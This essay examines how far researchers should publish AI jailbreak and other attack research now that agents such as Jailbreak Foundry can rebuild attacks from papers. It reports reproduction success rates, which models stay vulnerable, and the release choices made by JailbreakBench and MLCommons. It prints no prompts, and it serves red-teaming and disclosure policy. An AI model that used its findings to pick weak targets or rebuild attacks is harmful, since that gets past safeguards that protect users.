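# Publishing attack research when AI agents can run it from the paper

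## Why researchers publish attacks

Attack researchers find and demonstrate ways to defeat a safeguard or a security system. They work at universities, companies and government laboratories. Most of them publish papers, as other scientists do, which both the defenders and the attackers of a system can read. People were arguing about what such papers should leave out before computers existed. The argument has started again because AI agents can now take a research paper, write a program that carries out its method, and test it.

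*On the (In-)Security of Machine Learning* (Carlini, 2018) gives a harmless example from AI. An image classifier, a program that names what is in a picture, recognised a French bulldog with 95% confidence and a golden retriever with 96%, but it labelled two other pet photographs guacamole with 99.99% confidence. Threatpost's *RSAC 2019* (2019), published after a later talk by Carlini, explained that the trick is to alter the image so slightly that a person would not notice. Researchers call the result an adversarial example. The counterpart for chatbots is a jailbreak, an input that makes an AI model produce what its safeguards should block. Some writers, as in the blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, also count elaborate set-ups that split a harmful task among several agents.

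The example from cryptography concerns SHA-1, a hash function that reduces any file to a short fingerprint. People use the fingerprint to check that a file is the one they expect. This works only if nobody can produce a collision, meaning two different files with the same fingerprint. *Announcing the first SHA1 collision* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) presented two PDF files with different contents and the same SHA-1 fingerprint. A fraudster could use such a pair to swap one insurance contract for another with very different terms. The first phase of the computation took the equivalent of 6,500 years on one ordinary processor, and the second took the equivalent of 110 years on one graphics processor.

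A developer on WebKit, a browser engine, then accidentally broke the project's code repository by uploading those two files for a test. The repository began giving errors, and according to PCWorld's *SHA 1 collision can break SVN code repositories* (2017), every repository that ran on Subversion, a program for tracking changes to code, had the same problem. The files had become an exploit, a working program or input that takes advantage of a software flaw.

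Attack artifacts are the code, prompts, data and settings that let others rerun an attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a public store of jailbreak artifacts. Each entry contains the prompts, the model's responses, a verdict on each response, and details such as the number of queries the attack took. Uplift is how much a release adds to what an attacker could already do. *ADVERSA* (2026), a test of how chatbot safeguards hold up over several turns of conversation, names the general framings that succeeded, since the literature already described them. It withholds the exact wording because that could give attackers "operational uplift", though other researchers may ask for it.

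### The ladder of release

A researcher with a new attack can choose how much of it to release. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) listed things an AI researcher can release separately, from basic insights through detailed results and code to easy-to-use tools. For attack research, there are five levels of release, and SHA-1 provides an example of each.

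1. The fact that a weakness exists. According to Team Cinnamon, in *SHA-1 Collisions*, cryptographers had known of weaknesses in SHA-1 since work by Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues in 2004.
2. The general mechanism. In 2013 Marc Stevens outlined in theory how someone could produce a collision.
3. The full method in text. The 2017 team published a research paper on its techniques, together with the two sample files.
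4. The code. The team announced that it would wait 90 days, in line with Google's disclosure policy, before releasing a program that made new pairs.
5. A maintained tool, meaning a program that somebody keeps in working order and that a user need not understand.

Each step up in what researchers release lets less skilled readers use the attack, including defenders. Outsiders can sometimes reach the next step before the researchers release it. Three days after the SHA-1 announcement, Goregaokar (2017), in *Clarifying Misconceptions About SHAttered*, pointed to a website where anyone could upload two images and get back a colliding PDF pair. The sample files already contained the part of the attack that required heavy computation, so someone outside the team could put a tool online 87 days before the team was due to release its own code.

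When a jailbreak is written in ordinary English, its text is already what an attacker would run. *Blind Compliance* (2026), which compares one well-known jailbreak with the psychology of coercive control, says it could not make its argument without reprinting the jailbreak.

### Text out, code held back

Many researchers described their attacks in papers but didn't release the code. This compromise was easy to defend because colleagues could judge the idea and defenders learned what to look for, while anyone who wanted to use the attack still had to build it. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on the AI in self-driving cars, found source code for only 7 of 34 papers from security conferences. Among 12 works that attacked the cars' sensors, one had released its attack code.

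It is hard to tell how much of this was caution. The same survey found that more than half of the papers at computer vision and machine learning conferences came with code, and it attributed part of the gap to hardware, which is awkward to share. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacks and defences for language technology and found 36% of them "functionally closed-source". They counted this as a failing because, they say, full public disclosure in computer security normally includes the code. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, audited 54 papers that introduced AI agents for breaking into computer systems. They found that 39% released the code and another 11% published the offensive prompts but not the code. Only 7% withheld or restricted the code for stated security reasons. The remaining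 43% did not mention availability, so a good deal of the withholding was probably habit.

Some researchers now withhold an attack's detailed outputs instead of its code. *JailBound* (2026) released its code and summary results but withheld the generated prompts, attack records and trained models. That makes sense if the code is now less sensitive than the withheld material.

### Four assumptions behind openness

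The case for publishing attacks, and for drawing the line between text and code, rests on four assumptions:

1. Turning text into a working attack takes scarce skill.
2. Capable attackers would find the weakness anyway.
3. Publication makes defenders fix it.
4. Nobody can trust a claim that nobody can rerun.

Shevlane and Dafoe argued in 2020 that a publication helps attackers only as far as they have the "absorption and application capacity" to understand and use it. People with too little skill can do nothing with the paper, and people with a great deal would have worked out its contents alone. It makes the most difference to those in between, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone". Publishing code extends the zone down to the "script kiddie", who runs a program without understanding it, but adds little for an expert, who could rebuild the program from the paper. By this reasoning,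 it is worthwhile to publish the text and withhold the code. The argument is theoretical, though. Shevlane and Dafoe did not measure anyone's skill, and when they wrote, a person still had to build the attack from the paper.

The belief that attackers already know the methods researchers publish goes back at least to Victorian locksmiths. In *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, Tomlinson (1853) answered people who thought that open discussion of lockpicking would teach dishonesty. "Rogues are very keen in their profession," Tomlinson wrote, and they knew a good deal about lockpicking long before locksmiths discussed it among themselves. Tomlinson made the same argument about the adulteration of London's milk, since the milkmen already knew how to do it before it was exposed.

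Thirty years later the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs turned a similar idea into a design rule. Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a cipher system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. An army can change a key quickly, but a design that thousands of people use will eventually leak and is hard to replace. Claude Shannon later shortened the rule to "the enemy knows the system". Strictly, the principle is about what designers should assume, not what researchers should publish, but cryptographers drew a lesson about publication from it. If the designer has already assumed a fully informed enemy, open analysis gives that enemy little and lets everyone else find out whether the cipher is secure. The lesson applies less easily to a system that has no key to change, such as a chatbot whose weakness lies in how it learned to respond.

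AI researchers adopted the argument anyway. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which automated the search for jailbreaks, was published in full because the technique "ultimately would be discoverable by any dedicated team". The researchers judged the added harm small "for the time being" because hand-made jailbreaks were already circulating. *Blind Compliance* relies on the same reasoning three years later.

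Shevlane and Dafoe give two good replies to the argument that publishing an attack makes little difference. First, considering only the most capable attackers, such as states, overlooks the many weaker ones a paper would help. Second, a researcher who expects another group to publish soon anyway should ask what the whole field should do, since everyone in it can make the same argument.

The belief that publication makes defenders act comes from computer security, and SHA-1 is a fair example. NIST, the US standards agency, had deprecated the function in 2011, yet many systems still used it six years later. CWI, the Dutch research institute where Stevens worked, headed its statement *'Industry deprecation proved to be too slow'*, and the team said it hoped a practical attack would convince the industry to move. Within days of the WebKit accident, Subversion's developers released a script that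 blocked colliding files. The longer history of the buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for its data, also supports this belief. According to *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), one famous paper on the subject led to a few fundamentally new attacks and several general defences, without hundreds of academic variations on the original.

But this depends on there being a fix. Software patches often take only weeks to write, and they spread by automatic update. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a researcher's 2003 discovery of how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, where only replacing the locks fully solved the problem. Jailbreaks may be similarly hard to fix. The 2023 team told the affected companies before publishing and expected its printed examples to stop working, but it did not know whether anyone could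 adequately address the underlying problem.

The benefit of publishing also depends on someone telling the defender. The usual practice in security is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers tell a product's maker privately and tell the public after a fix or a deadline. Lent and colleagues found that none of the 80 papers they reviewed explicitly declared following this practice. In Happe and Cito's audit, 17% of the papers involved bypassing a model's safeguards, and none of those reported telling the model's provider.

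The demand for attacks that others can rerun comes from experimental science. Cryptographers share it because they trust a cipher when many people have tried and failed to break it. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) applied this reasoning to AI, arguing that developers who don't study attacks will probably fool themselves into believing the models they release are safe. The attacks also need checking. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) broke thirteen published defences. Each defence's authors were told before publication, and those from twelve of the thirteen papers confirmed the results.

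Within hours of the SHA-1 announcement, someone on a cryptography mailing list had checked it. In *Google announces concrete SHA-1 collision*, Chkoreff (2017) reported downloading the two files, confirming that they differed and computing the fingerprint, and wrote "It's real". That night, in *Google announces practical SHA-1 collision attack*, Gutmann (2017) joked about claims that nobody can check by also announcing a collision, supposedly found in ten minutes on "a fully functional quantum computer".

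Chkoreff needed only the two files and never saw the code that made them. Evidence that an attack works can therefore contain much less than someone would need to repeat it. AI research seldom has such self-contained evidence, because whether a jailbreak works depends on fine choices in how researchers run the model and judge its answers, as *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) points out. Withholding material can then make results harder to check. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) withheld its exploit instructions, patches and raw records of what the AI agents did while the flaws awaited disclosure, and acknowledged that this "limits independent reexecution".

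### Two opposite conclusions

A paper-to-code agent is an AI system that reads a research paper, then writes and tests a program that carries out the paper's method. One such agent, *Jailbreak Foundry*, has already rebuilt 30 published jailbreak attacks. This bears on the assumption that readers need skill to turn a paper into a working attack. If an agent can supply that skill, publishing an attack without its code no longer protects anyone, and people could draw two opposite conclusions from that.

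One position is that researchers should release everything, because withholding code no longer stops attackers and only hinders people who want to test their own systems or check a result. Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 partly agrees. In a 2026 SC Media commentary, *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, McKee argues that researchers should keep publishing code that demonstrates a flaw, but with discipline, because careless disclosure does damage. The commentary acknowledges that public code helps unskilled attackers, and opens with a flaw for which attackers used such code against more than 50 organisations within hours. But McKee argues that strong attackers write their own exploits, and that defenders can now feed published code to an AI model and get rules for detecting the attack within seconds. Rapid7 sells security products, so it has an interest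 in the answer. The argument about defenders is also weaker if an agent can easily rebuild missing code, because defenders then lose little when researchers withhold it.

The other conclusion is that researchers should withhold more. On this view, the text is now the attack, so a researcher who would have kept the code private in 2020 should now keep the method private for the same reason, and perhaps the mechanism too. Virologists had this argument in 2011 and 2012 over the written methods in two bird flu papers. But withholding more conflicts with the other assumptions, because defenders cannot fix a weakness that nobody describes to them, and a bare statement that one exists is close to Gutmann's joke.

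People can argue either for publishing an attack in full or for withholding details on the grounds that readers can now have an AI agent run it from the paper. Which conclusion is right depends on how far capable attackers are ahead of the published research, whether a fix exists and reaches people in time, and how much a paper must reveal for others to check its claims.

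## Jailbreak Foundry: from paper to working attack in half an hour

In February 2026 Zhicheng Fang and colleagues, from the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Tsinghua University and the University of Melbourne, published *Jailbreak Foundry*, a paper describing a system of the same name. ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, later chose the work for a talk. The team had a defensive purpose. People who test chatbots want to run all the known jailbreaks against many models under the same conditions, but first somebody has to read each paper, work out the attack and write a program to run it. The team says this often happened weeks or months after a paper came out, so the tests lagged behind the attacks.

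Jailbreak Foundry is a set of agents that turn jailbreak papers into code. They work from the paper, along with the authors' code where usable code exists, and check the finished program against the paper. They rebuilt 30 attacks from 26 papers in an average of 28.2 minutes each, and no person wrote any of the code. The fastest took 3 minutes and the slowest 96. Those times include writing the code and some short trial runs, but not the longer run that measured how well each finished attack worked.

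For that longer run, the team copied the conditions of the original paper as closely as it could, using the same harmful requests, the same target model and, where possible, the same judge. It then compared attack success rates, the share of attempts that produced the forbidden result according to the judge. On average, the rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 percentage points above the published rates. Misses in opposite directions cancel out in that average, and the typical gap ignoring direction was 5.7 points. The results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it, and only two attacks scored more than 10 points below.

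The procedure also slightly inflates the average as a measure of accuracy. If a program fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, the agents made a second, more thorough attempt, and the system kept the better version. It left programs that exceeded the published rate unchanged. On the six attacks with the largest initial gaps, the second attempt cut the mean shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6, which raised the average for all 30 attacks by about 1.7 points. But an attacker would work the same way, because they could compare their own success rate with the published one to see whether their version was working yet.

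### What withholding code still buys

Twenty-two of the 30 attacks came with usable code, which the agents could consult. For the other eight, from seven papers, they had only the text. The published success rates of those eight average 90.0%, and the rebuilt versions average 85.6%. Six of the eight fell short, the worst by 11.8 points. The 22 rebuilt with code averaged 83.8%, against a published 81.8%. On these figures, working without code left the agents four or five points below the published results, a gap that would hardly matter to an attacker.

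The team also ran a test that seems to support the opposite conclusion. They rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the authors' code as well. Adding the code raised the mean success rate from 66.5% to 86.3%.

| Attacks | Rebuilt from text alone | Rebuilt with the authors' code | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 without usable code | 85.6% | – | 90.0% |
| 22 with usable code | – | 83.8% | 81.8% |
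| 5 rebuilt both ways | 66.5% | 86.3% | 77.0% |

Part of the disagreement comes from how the team chose the five attacks. It took some recent methods, the attacks whose rebuilt versions had gained most over their published rates, and one older attack for comparison. Two of the five were therefore included because their versions with code had beaten the published rates by unusually large margins, 20 and 16.4 points. This inflates the average with code, which is 9.3 points above the published average, so nearly half of the apparent benefit of having the code is success that the original attacks never had. Without code, the five fell 10.5 points short of the published rates, which are the baseline used to score the eight text-only attacks.

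That is still more than twice the shortfall for the eight, and two elaborate attacks account for it. Having the code added about 5, 5, 10, 35 and 49 points to the five attacks. For the three with small gains, the version built from text alone came close to the published rate or beat it. The papers for the other two omitted many default settings and much of the supporting machinery, and the agents guessed badly. The eight text-only attacks were probably simpler, since the agents' programs for them average about 335 lines, against about 670 for the five. Researchers may also feel less need to publish code when the whole attack fits in the paper.

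The five-attack test has the better design because it compares the same attack with and without code, but five attacks chosen partly for their results cannot give a typical figure. The eight attacks from papers without usable code are a more natural sample, but nobody knows how much better the agents would have done with it. Withholding the code of a simple jailbreak now seems to provide very little protection. For an elaborate one, it might reduce an attacker's success rate by a third to a half.

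Even that protection may not last. The team found that the authors' code mostly settled small implementation details and added no new ideas. A better agent can find such details by trial and error, and of the six attacks that got a second attempt, five improved. Someone who wants a single harmful answer can also ignore averages, rebuild several attacks and keep whichever works.

Companies that sell access to AI models could try to stop customers from using them for this work. To see how much the choice of model mattered, the team replaced the commercial model that interpreted the papers with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The success rate fell from 100% to 46% on an elaborate attack and from 72.4% to 54% on one of medium difficulty, but rose from 79.2% to 82% on a simple attack rebuilt from text alone. The other parts of the system still used commercial models, and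 the team tested only three attacks this way. But if simple attacks don't need the best model, refusals by the leading companies will not protect them from such attacks for long.

### Withholding part of the text

A researcher who accepts that withholding code does little could try cutting material from the paper itself. *Paper2Skill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. It describes a cheaper system that does the same job as Jailbreak Foundry. The system turns a jailbreak paper into written instructions that another AI model can follow, so nobody has to generate a new program for each paper.

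This took about 33,000 tokens per paper. (Tokens are the word fragments in which AI companies measure use.) *Jailbreak Foundry* used 3.86 million per attack on a sample of 12, but 3.24 million of those were cached, so the raw count overstates the cost. The system that used fewer tokens also leaves more work for later, since writing each test took another 70,000 tokens or so.

Wu and colleagues compared six rebuilt methods with their published results. The averages were nearly identical, at 72.65% and 72.86%, but individual results ranged from 34 points below the published figure to 37.5 points above it. The typical gap, ignoring direction, works out at 16.7 points, about three times that of *Jailbreak Foundry*. Wu and colleagues ran each method only once, and they warn that the close averages do not show that the methods are equally effective.

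One method scored 28% in its paper and 65.5% when rebuilt, so the rebuilt version is hard to call a faithful copy. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a benchmark for rebuilding papers across several sciences, notes that earlier work had already established that a final score alone cannot show fidelity to a paper. Fidelity matters a great deal to a scientist checking a result, but an attacker would be happy with an unfaithful copy that worked better than the original.

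In the experiment relevant to redaction, Wu and colleagues gave the system different parts of nine papers and ran 180 tests for each kind of excerpt. All the tests targeted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| What the system received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Excerpts from the beginning, middle and end | 60.6% |
| A summary of those excerpts | 53.9% |
| The best single paragraph on the method | 42.8% |
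| The first suitable paragraph on the method | 35.0% |
| The opening part of the paper | 33.3% |
| One background paragraph | 32.2% |

The excerpts from across the paper and the opening part were both limited to 24,000 characters, so they differed mainly in where the text came from. Useful information was evidently scattered through the papers, so cutting one paragraph, or even one section, would probably leave much of it in place. A summary kept almost nine tenths of the success rate. Someone redacting a paper would have to find the method everywhere it appeared, including in the examples and appendices.

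The last row is more surprising, because the system succeeded in 32.2% of the tests with only a background paragraph, which does not explain the attack. A capable model that has been told to write a jailbreak can apparently make some progress on its own. It is unclear how much the paragraph contributed, because no test left the paper out altogether. The model may also have seen some of these papers in training and filled gaps from memory, which would be less likely with an unpublished attack.

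Redaction did make a difference, since the success rate with the least useful text was about half the rate with the most useful. But the experiment is only a rough guide, because Wu and colleagues chose most of the excerpts by position or simple rules, and nobody tried to remove the dangerous parts while keeping the rest readable. GPT-4o is also an easy target. The details in the paper could matter more against a model that resists generic attempts, so removing them could do more good.

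### Which attacks and which models

The 30 attacks are not a random sample of attack research, because the team considered only papers that reported results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, two public sets of harmful requests. It also included only text-based attacks and excluded any that need access to a model's internal workings. In its plans for future work, the team says that supporting image-based attacks and attacks that need this access would take further engineering.

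A more serious gap is that the paper reports results for 30 reproduced attacks but not how many papers the agents tried and failed to reproduce. The team presumably expects some failures, because the software it later released tracks them. If the agents had failed completely on another 30 papers, withholding code would look much more useful than it does from the successes alone. The 85.6% is best read as a measure of how well text-only attacks work once an agent has rebuilt them.

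AI models made most of the judgments about whether an attack had succeeded. In three of the eight text-only cases, the team used GPT-4o where the original researchers had used human judges, which may explain part of the difference between 85.6% and 90.0%. The team also audited four rebuilt attacks by hand and examined the behaviour of two more, and found that all six kept the logic of the originals. But all six were attacks with published code. For the text-only attacks, the team had no original program to compare with, so the main evidence that the agents rebuilt them correctly is that they succeeded about as often as the papers reported.

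The age of the target models matters too. In 28 of the 30 comparisons with published results, the target was GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The team then ran all 30 attacks against ten models with the same requests and the same judge. The mean success rate was 74.5% on GPT-4o but 29.5% on GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model, and 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Half of the attacks never worked on GPT-OSS-120B.

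The low averages are only partly reassuring. An attack rebuilt in half an hour may no longer work well, but one succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-5.1 and another 82% of the time on GPT-OSS-120B. An attacker with all 30 programs needs to find only one that works, and the system makes it easy to run them all.

Attackers can also choose a weaker model. Wu and colleagues tried a different set of 30 methods on three more recent models. The pooled success rate was 11.4% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 31.3% on GPT-5.5, but 90.6% on DeepSeek V4-pro. Changing the target model made far more difference here than the authors' code did in the five-attack test. For a researcher deciding what to publish, which models are still vulnerable may therefore matter more than whether to include the code.

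### Most research papers are harder to rebuild

Agents do much worse on machine learning papers in general. In 2025 OpenAI released *PaperBench*, a test of whether agents can replicate 20 conference papers without the authors' code. The papers' authors helped write the marking scheme, which split the work into 8,316 small tasks. According to The Decoder, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%, and one built on GPT-4o scored 4.1%.

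By April 2026, the system in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) averaged 33.7% on the same 20 papers. A newer AI model graded its work, so the two scores are only roughly comparable. They suggest steady progress, but remain far below the near-complete success that *Jailbreak Foundry* reports.

The newest figures come from *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, September 2026), which gave agents one result to reproduce from each of 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. When the authors had released their code, data and trained model, the best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers. The best rate was 27% when the trained model was missing and the agent had to train its own, and 15% when the code was missing.

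Those numbers may overstate how effective withholding code is. Each group contained different papers, so the drop from 41% to 15% may partly reflect harder papers, a problem that also affects the eight text-only jailbreaks. Three of the four agents used open-weight models, and none used the leading companies' strongest models. The agents also gave up early, using on average only 29% of the allowed computing time in failed attempts. Their most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. *Jailbreak Foundry* has that check built in, and its agents try again when the numbers are too low.

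Jailbreaks are also unusually easy to rebuild compared with other research. To reproduce many machine learning papers, an agent has to assemble data, install awkward software and train a model for hours on expensive hardware. The attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* are mostly ways of composing text and sending it to a chatbot, and in many cases the crucial wording is printed in the attack's original paper. The team had also already written a library to handle what jailbreaks have in common. On average, 82.5% of an attack's code came from that library, and the agents wrote the rest.

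So the half-hour time depends on a purpose-built system and a narrow class of attack. The team observes that general-purpose agents often fail on jailbreak papers. The result also does not show how well agents can write exploits from descriptions of software flaws, where a working attack has to fit the details of a particular program.

### What the team released

*Jailbreak Foundry* is at the top level of the ladder of release. The team released it as an installable package under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute it freely. Anyone who wants to repeat the work can now skip the engineering. The release covers the 30 rebuilt attacks, the system that converts papers into programs, and a tool that searches for recent jailbreak papers, picks out the suitable ones and tries to rebuild their attacks.

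Runnable versions of eight attacks whose papers had no usable code are now public. It is unclear from the results whether the researchers withheld the code on purpose. Researchers can still decide not to publish code, but they can no longer expect that decision to keep code from becoming public.

The paper discusses the risks in one short paragraph, which acknowledges that the system "may lower the barrier for misuse by making attacks easier to reproduce" and advocates responsible deployment and release practices without naming any. In the slides for their conference talk on *Jailbreak Foundry*, the researchers went further and wrote, "we do not publish operational attack recipes". That is hard to reconcile with a package of runnable attacks, unless they meant only the paper and the talk.

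There is a reasonable case for the release because all of the methods were already public, newer models resist most of them, and people who test chatbots need working copies. The 30 attacks probably help attackers only modestly, and that help should shrink as companies replace the vulnerable models. The conversion system is more worrying because it also works on future papers and should improve whenever someone plugs in a better model. The short impact statement does not cover the risks of the attacks and the conversion system separately.

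For their own system, Wu and colleagues recommend reviewing the risks of each rebuilt attack before release, then deciding what to make public and under what conditions to give access to the rest. They do not specify who should do the review or what would count as too risky to release.

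## JailbreakBench and MLCommons: open and withheld attack details

A jailbreak benchmark is a standard test of how well AI models resist known jailbreaks, and whoever runs one has to decide what to release for a whole collection of attacks at once. In 2024 a mostly academic group published the prompts in its benchmark, JailbreakBench, and expected anyone adding an attack to do the same. In 2026 MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that builds AI benchmarks, published its results but withheld the prompts, the code and the names of the attacks.

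### Open prompts in 2024

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) created *JailbreakBench* to make jailbreak papers comparable. Researchers were measuring success and cost in different ways, many withheld their prompts or code, and others tested commercial models that kept changing. The benchmark has a fixed list of 100 harmful requests, a fixed judge, a public leaderboard and a public collection of jailbreak prompts with the models' responses.

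To add an attack, a researcher submitted the prompts it had produced and the settings used to produce them. The researcher could prove that the attack worked without sharing the program that wrote the prompts and could write more. But the prompts may be more useful than the program to an unskilled attacker, because they are ready to use.

Chao and colleagues acknowledged that others in the field had hesitated to release jailbreak prompts, but gave three reasons for publishing theirs. The code for most jailbreak attacks was already public, so malicious users could produce similar prompts. Most of the information the prompts extracted was available through search engines, because models are trained on web text. And developers could train their models to resist the published prompts. The team sent its prompts and results to leading AI companies before publishing them.

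The first reason has become stronger, since an agent can now rebuild many attacks from the paper even when the code is private. The second is weaker now. It was reasonable for 100 requests and the models of 2024, when getting a phishing email out of a chatbot gained someone little. But a model that can do a day of skilled work may produce material that isn't on any website.

The benchmark's results offer some support for the third reason. One popular handwritten jailbreak worked on 90% of the requests against Vicuna, an open-weight model, but on none against GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably patched its models against the prompt because it was so well known. This evidence is only suggestive, because the prompt also failed every time on Llama 2, a cautious open-weight model that refused more than 60% of a set of harmless requests. Still, OpenAI could update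 its own models, which nobody could do for the copies of Vicuna that people had already downloaded.

Publishing the prompts also let other people check the results. An automated attack from 2023 succeeded 3% of the time against Llama 2 and 4% against GPT-4, lower rates than earlier studies had reported. Chao and colleagues attributed this mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge, and anyone could download the prompts and responses to see whether they were right. Within two months of the first release, other researchers, including the team behind Google's Gemini 1.5, were using parts of the benchmark.

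### Why MLCommons withholds its attacks

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests in 11 categories, ranging from defamation to weapons of mass harm. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the requests as written to 18.65% after they were rewritten with jailbreaks.

| Material | JailbreakBench (2024) | MLCommons v1.0 (2026) |
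|---|---|---|
| Names of the attacks | Public | Withheld |
| Attack prompts and responses | Public | Withheld |
| Judge | Model and instructions public | Rules and error rates public, models and instructions withheld |
| Results for each model | Public for each attack | Public overall, withheld by type of attack and harm |

The MLCommons team took all its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so the methods are already available to anyone who looks. The team keeps secret which attacks it chose and how it set them up. For each attack, it tried a range of documented settings on about 15 practice requests and kept the settings that succeeded most often. Getting hold of the collection would give an attacker real uplift by saving the work of finding, rebuilding and tuning a dozen attacks, though that uplift shrinks as agents get better at the same work.

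Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible, because nobody can recall a published result. This is a good reason to wait when in doubt, since a team can still release the material later. It doesn't settle how long to wait, though, because each month of delay keeps the material from people who could use it for defence.

They also judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause, whereas Chao and colleagues had mostly considered what a typical misuser would gain. They looked at how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be, whether the content had any lawful use, and how sophisticated the likely attackers were. They also asked whether attackers lacked information or something else, because a model's answer adds little if someone already knows how to make a weapon but cannot get the materials.

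Weapons of mass harm came out badly on this test because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and hard to contain, and because specialised knowledge is what holds most attackers back. For this category the team expects never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the models. (The pooled rate of unsafe responses rose from 3.65% to 17.85% under attack.)

Child sexual exploitation received equal scrutiny because the content has no lawful purpose. The team expects to publish each model's results for this category in future versions, since child-safety experts said the results would help organisations that respond to abuse. The team will therefore probably be more open about this category than about weapons.

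For now, the team does not publish any model's results for individual categories, even defamation, mainly because the results are too unreliable. A consortium member had proposed that such sensitive results include margins of error, and the team accepted this condition but could not yet meet it. Readers who notice the gap might wrongly assume that the team withheld the results mainly because they are dangerous.

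### Keeping the test secret from developers

The team's second motive is to stop developers from training their models on the test. If developers know the prompts, they can teach a model to refuse them without making it better at resisting new ones. If they know the judge, they can also tune the model's answers to score well with it, so the team withholds the judge's components too.

Chao and colleagues counted training on published jailbreaks as a benefit. Such training can improve a model, but it can also make the same prompts useless for measuring the improvement. A benchmark can address this by publishing some prompts for training and withholding others for testing. MLCommons already does this in its ordinary safety benchmark, which divides more than 24,000 prompts per language between a public practice set and a private official set.

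If the aim of secrecy is to prevent misuse, researchers should still privately give developers the exact attack so that they can fix the model, but developers are the main people to keep it from if the aim is to prevent cheating. MLCommons gave developers 14 days' notice before publication, and its policy is to describe in general terms how a model failed while protecting the test prompts. That is less than Chao and colleagues gave the companies in 2024, and less than a software maker normally gets under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, where the private report contains enough detail to reproduce the flaw.

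The team tested only open-weight models, partly to keep its prompts secret, since a company that runs its own model can store whatever people send it. Some companies' terms of service may also forbid this kind of testing. The first full version therefore omits the strongest commercial models, although they have the most users and their makers can still patch them.

### What an outsider can check

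An outsider can read the scoring rules, see which models the team tested and how it chose them, and browse the public pool of about 12,000 requests from which it drew the 264. An outsider can also calculate the counts behind some of the published percentages. With 24 requests per category and eight models, each category has 192 responses to unmodified requests, so the 3.65% for weapons means seven unsafe responses. Seven responses are a weak basis for estimating how much worse the models became under attack.

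A bigger problem is that the automated judge's published error rates don't fit the benchmark's headline figures. The team compared the judge with human labels on 859 responses, most of them labelled by one person, and found that it missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the benchmark responses as unsafe, even if all of them had been safe. Both headline figures are far lower, so the judge must have behaved differently on the benchmark than on the labelled responses, perhaps because the labelled ones were harder to judge.

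Maple and colleagues warn readers not to treat the rates as precise, and say that the judge's errors may differ between ordinary and jailbroken responses. That could distort the headline finding, a difference of 7.57 percentage points between the two. Only someone with access to the responses could read a few hundred and estimate how much of the difference is real.

The results for individual models are also hard to interpret. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. One of them was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Wu and colleagues had jailbroken in most of their tests. The two teams used different attacks, requests and judges, and any of these could explain the contrast. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand them, or that the judge may have failed to understand the responses. They cannot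 yet tell which, and few others can help them find out because the evidence is withheld.

Comparing results over time is difficult for the same reason. The gap fell from 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark to 7.57, but Maple and colleagues caution that this does not show that models have become safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. If the attacks had been open, another team could have run the old set on the new models.

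The team reserves the full evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers, an arrangement that resembles managed access in biology. So far, one member organisation has reviewed the attack programs. The paper's disclosure section gives no criteria for who counts as a trusted researcher. One author works at Google DeepMind, and two of the eight tested models are Google's. This is a good reason to want an auditor from outside the consortium, though it isn't evidence of bias.

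To its credit, the team reports mistakes that an outsider could not have found. After the tests, it discovered that it had used one of the eight models both to help write attack prompts and to choose settings, which may have made that model look weaker than it is. Readers have to trust that the team noticed and reported every such problem.

### Conference rules on code and harm

Before jailbreaks existed, AI researchers were already arguing about whether to withhold work. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text, but released only a small version because it worried that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. By then two recent graduates had published a copy of about the same size. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a group of companies, universities and charities,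 recommended that researchers discuss possible harms of their work and that conferences review risky papers separately.

Conferences now have rules on both harm and openness, and attack research falls under both. The strictest demands for sharing come from USENIX Security, one of the main computer security conferences, which introduced an open-science policy in 2025. For the 2026 conference, USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) required authors to provide code, data and other artifacts with their submissions so that reviewers could use them. Under USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy*, a paper that doesn't comply faces rejection even after conditional acceptance.

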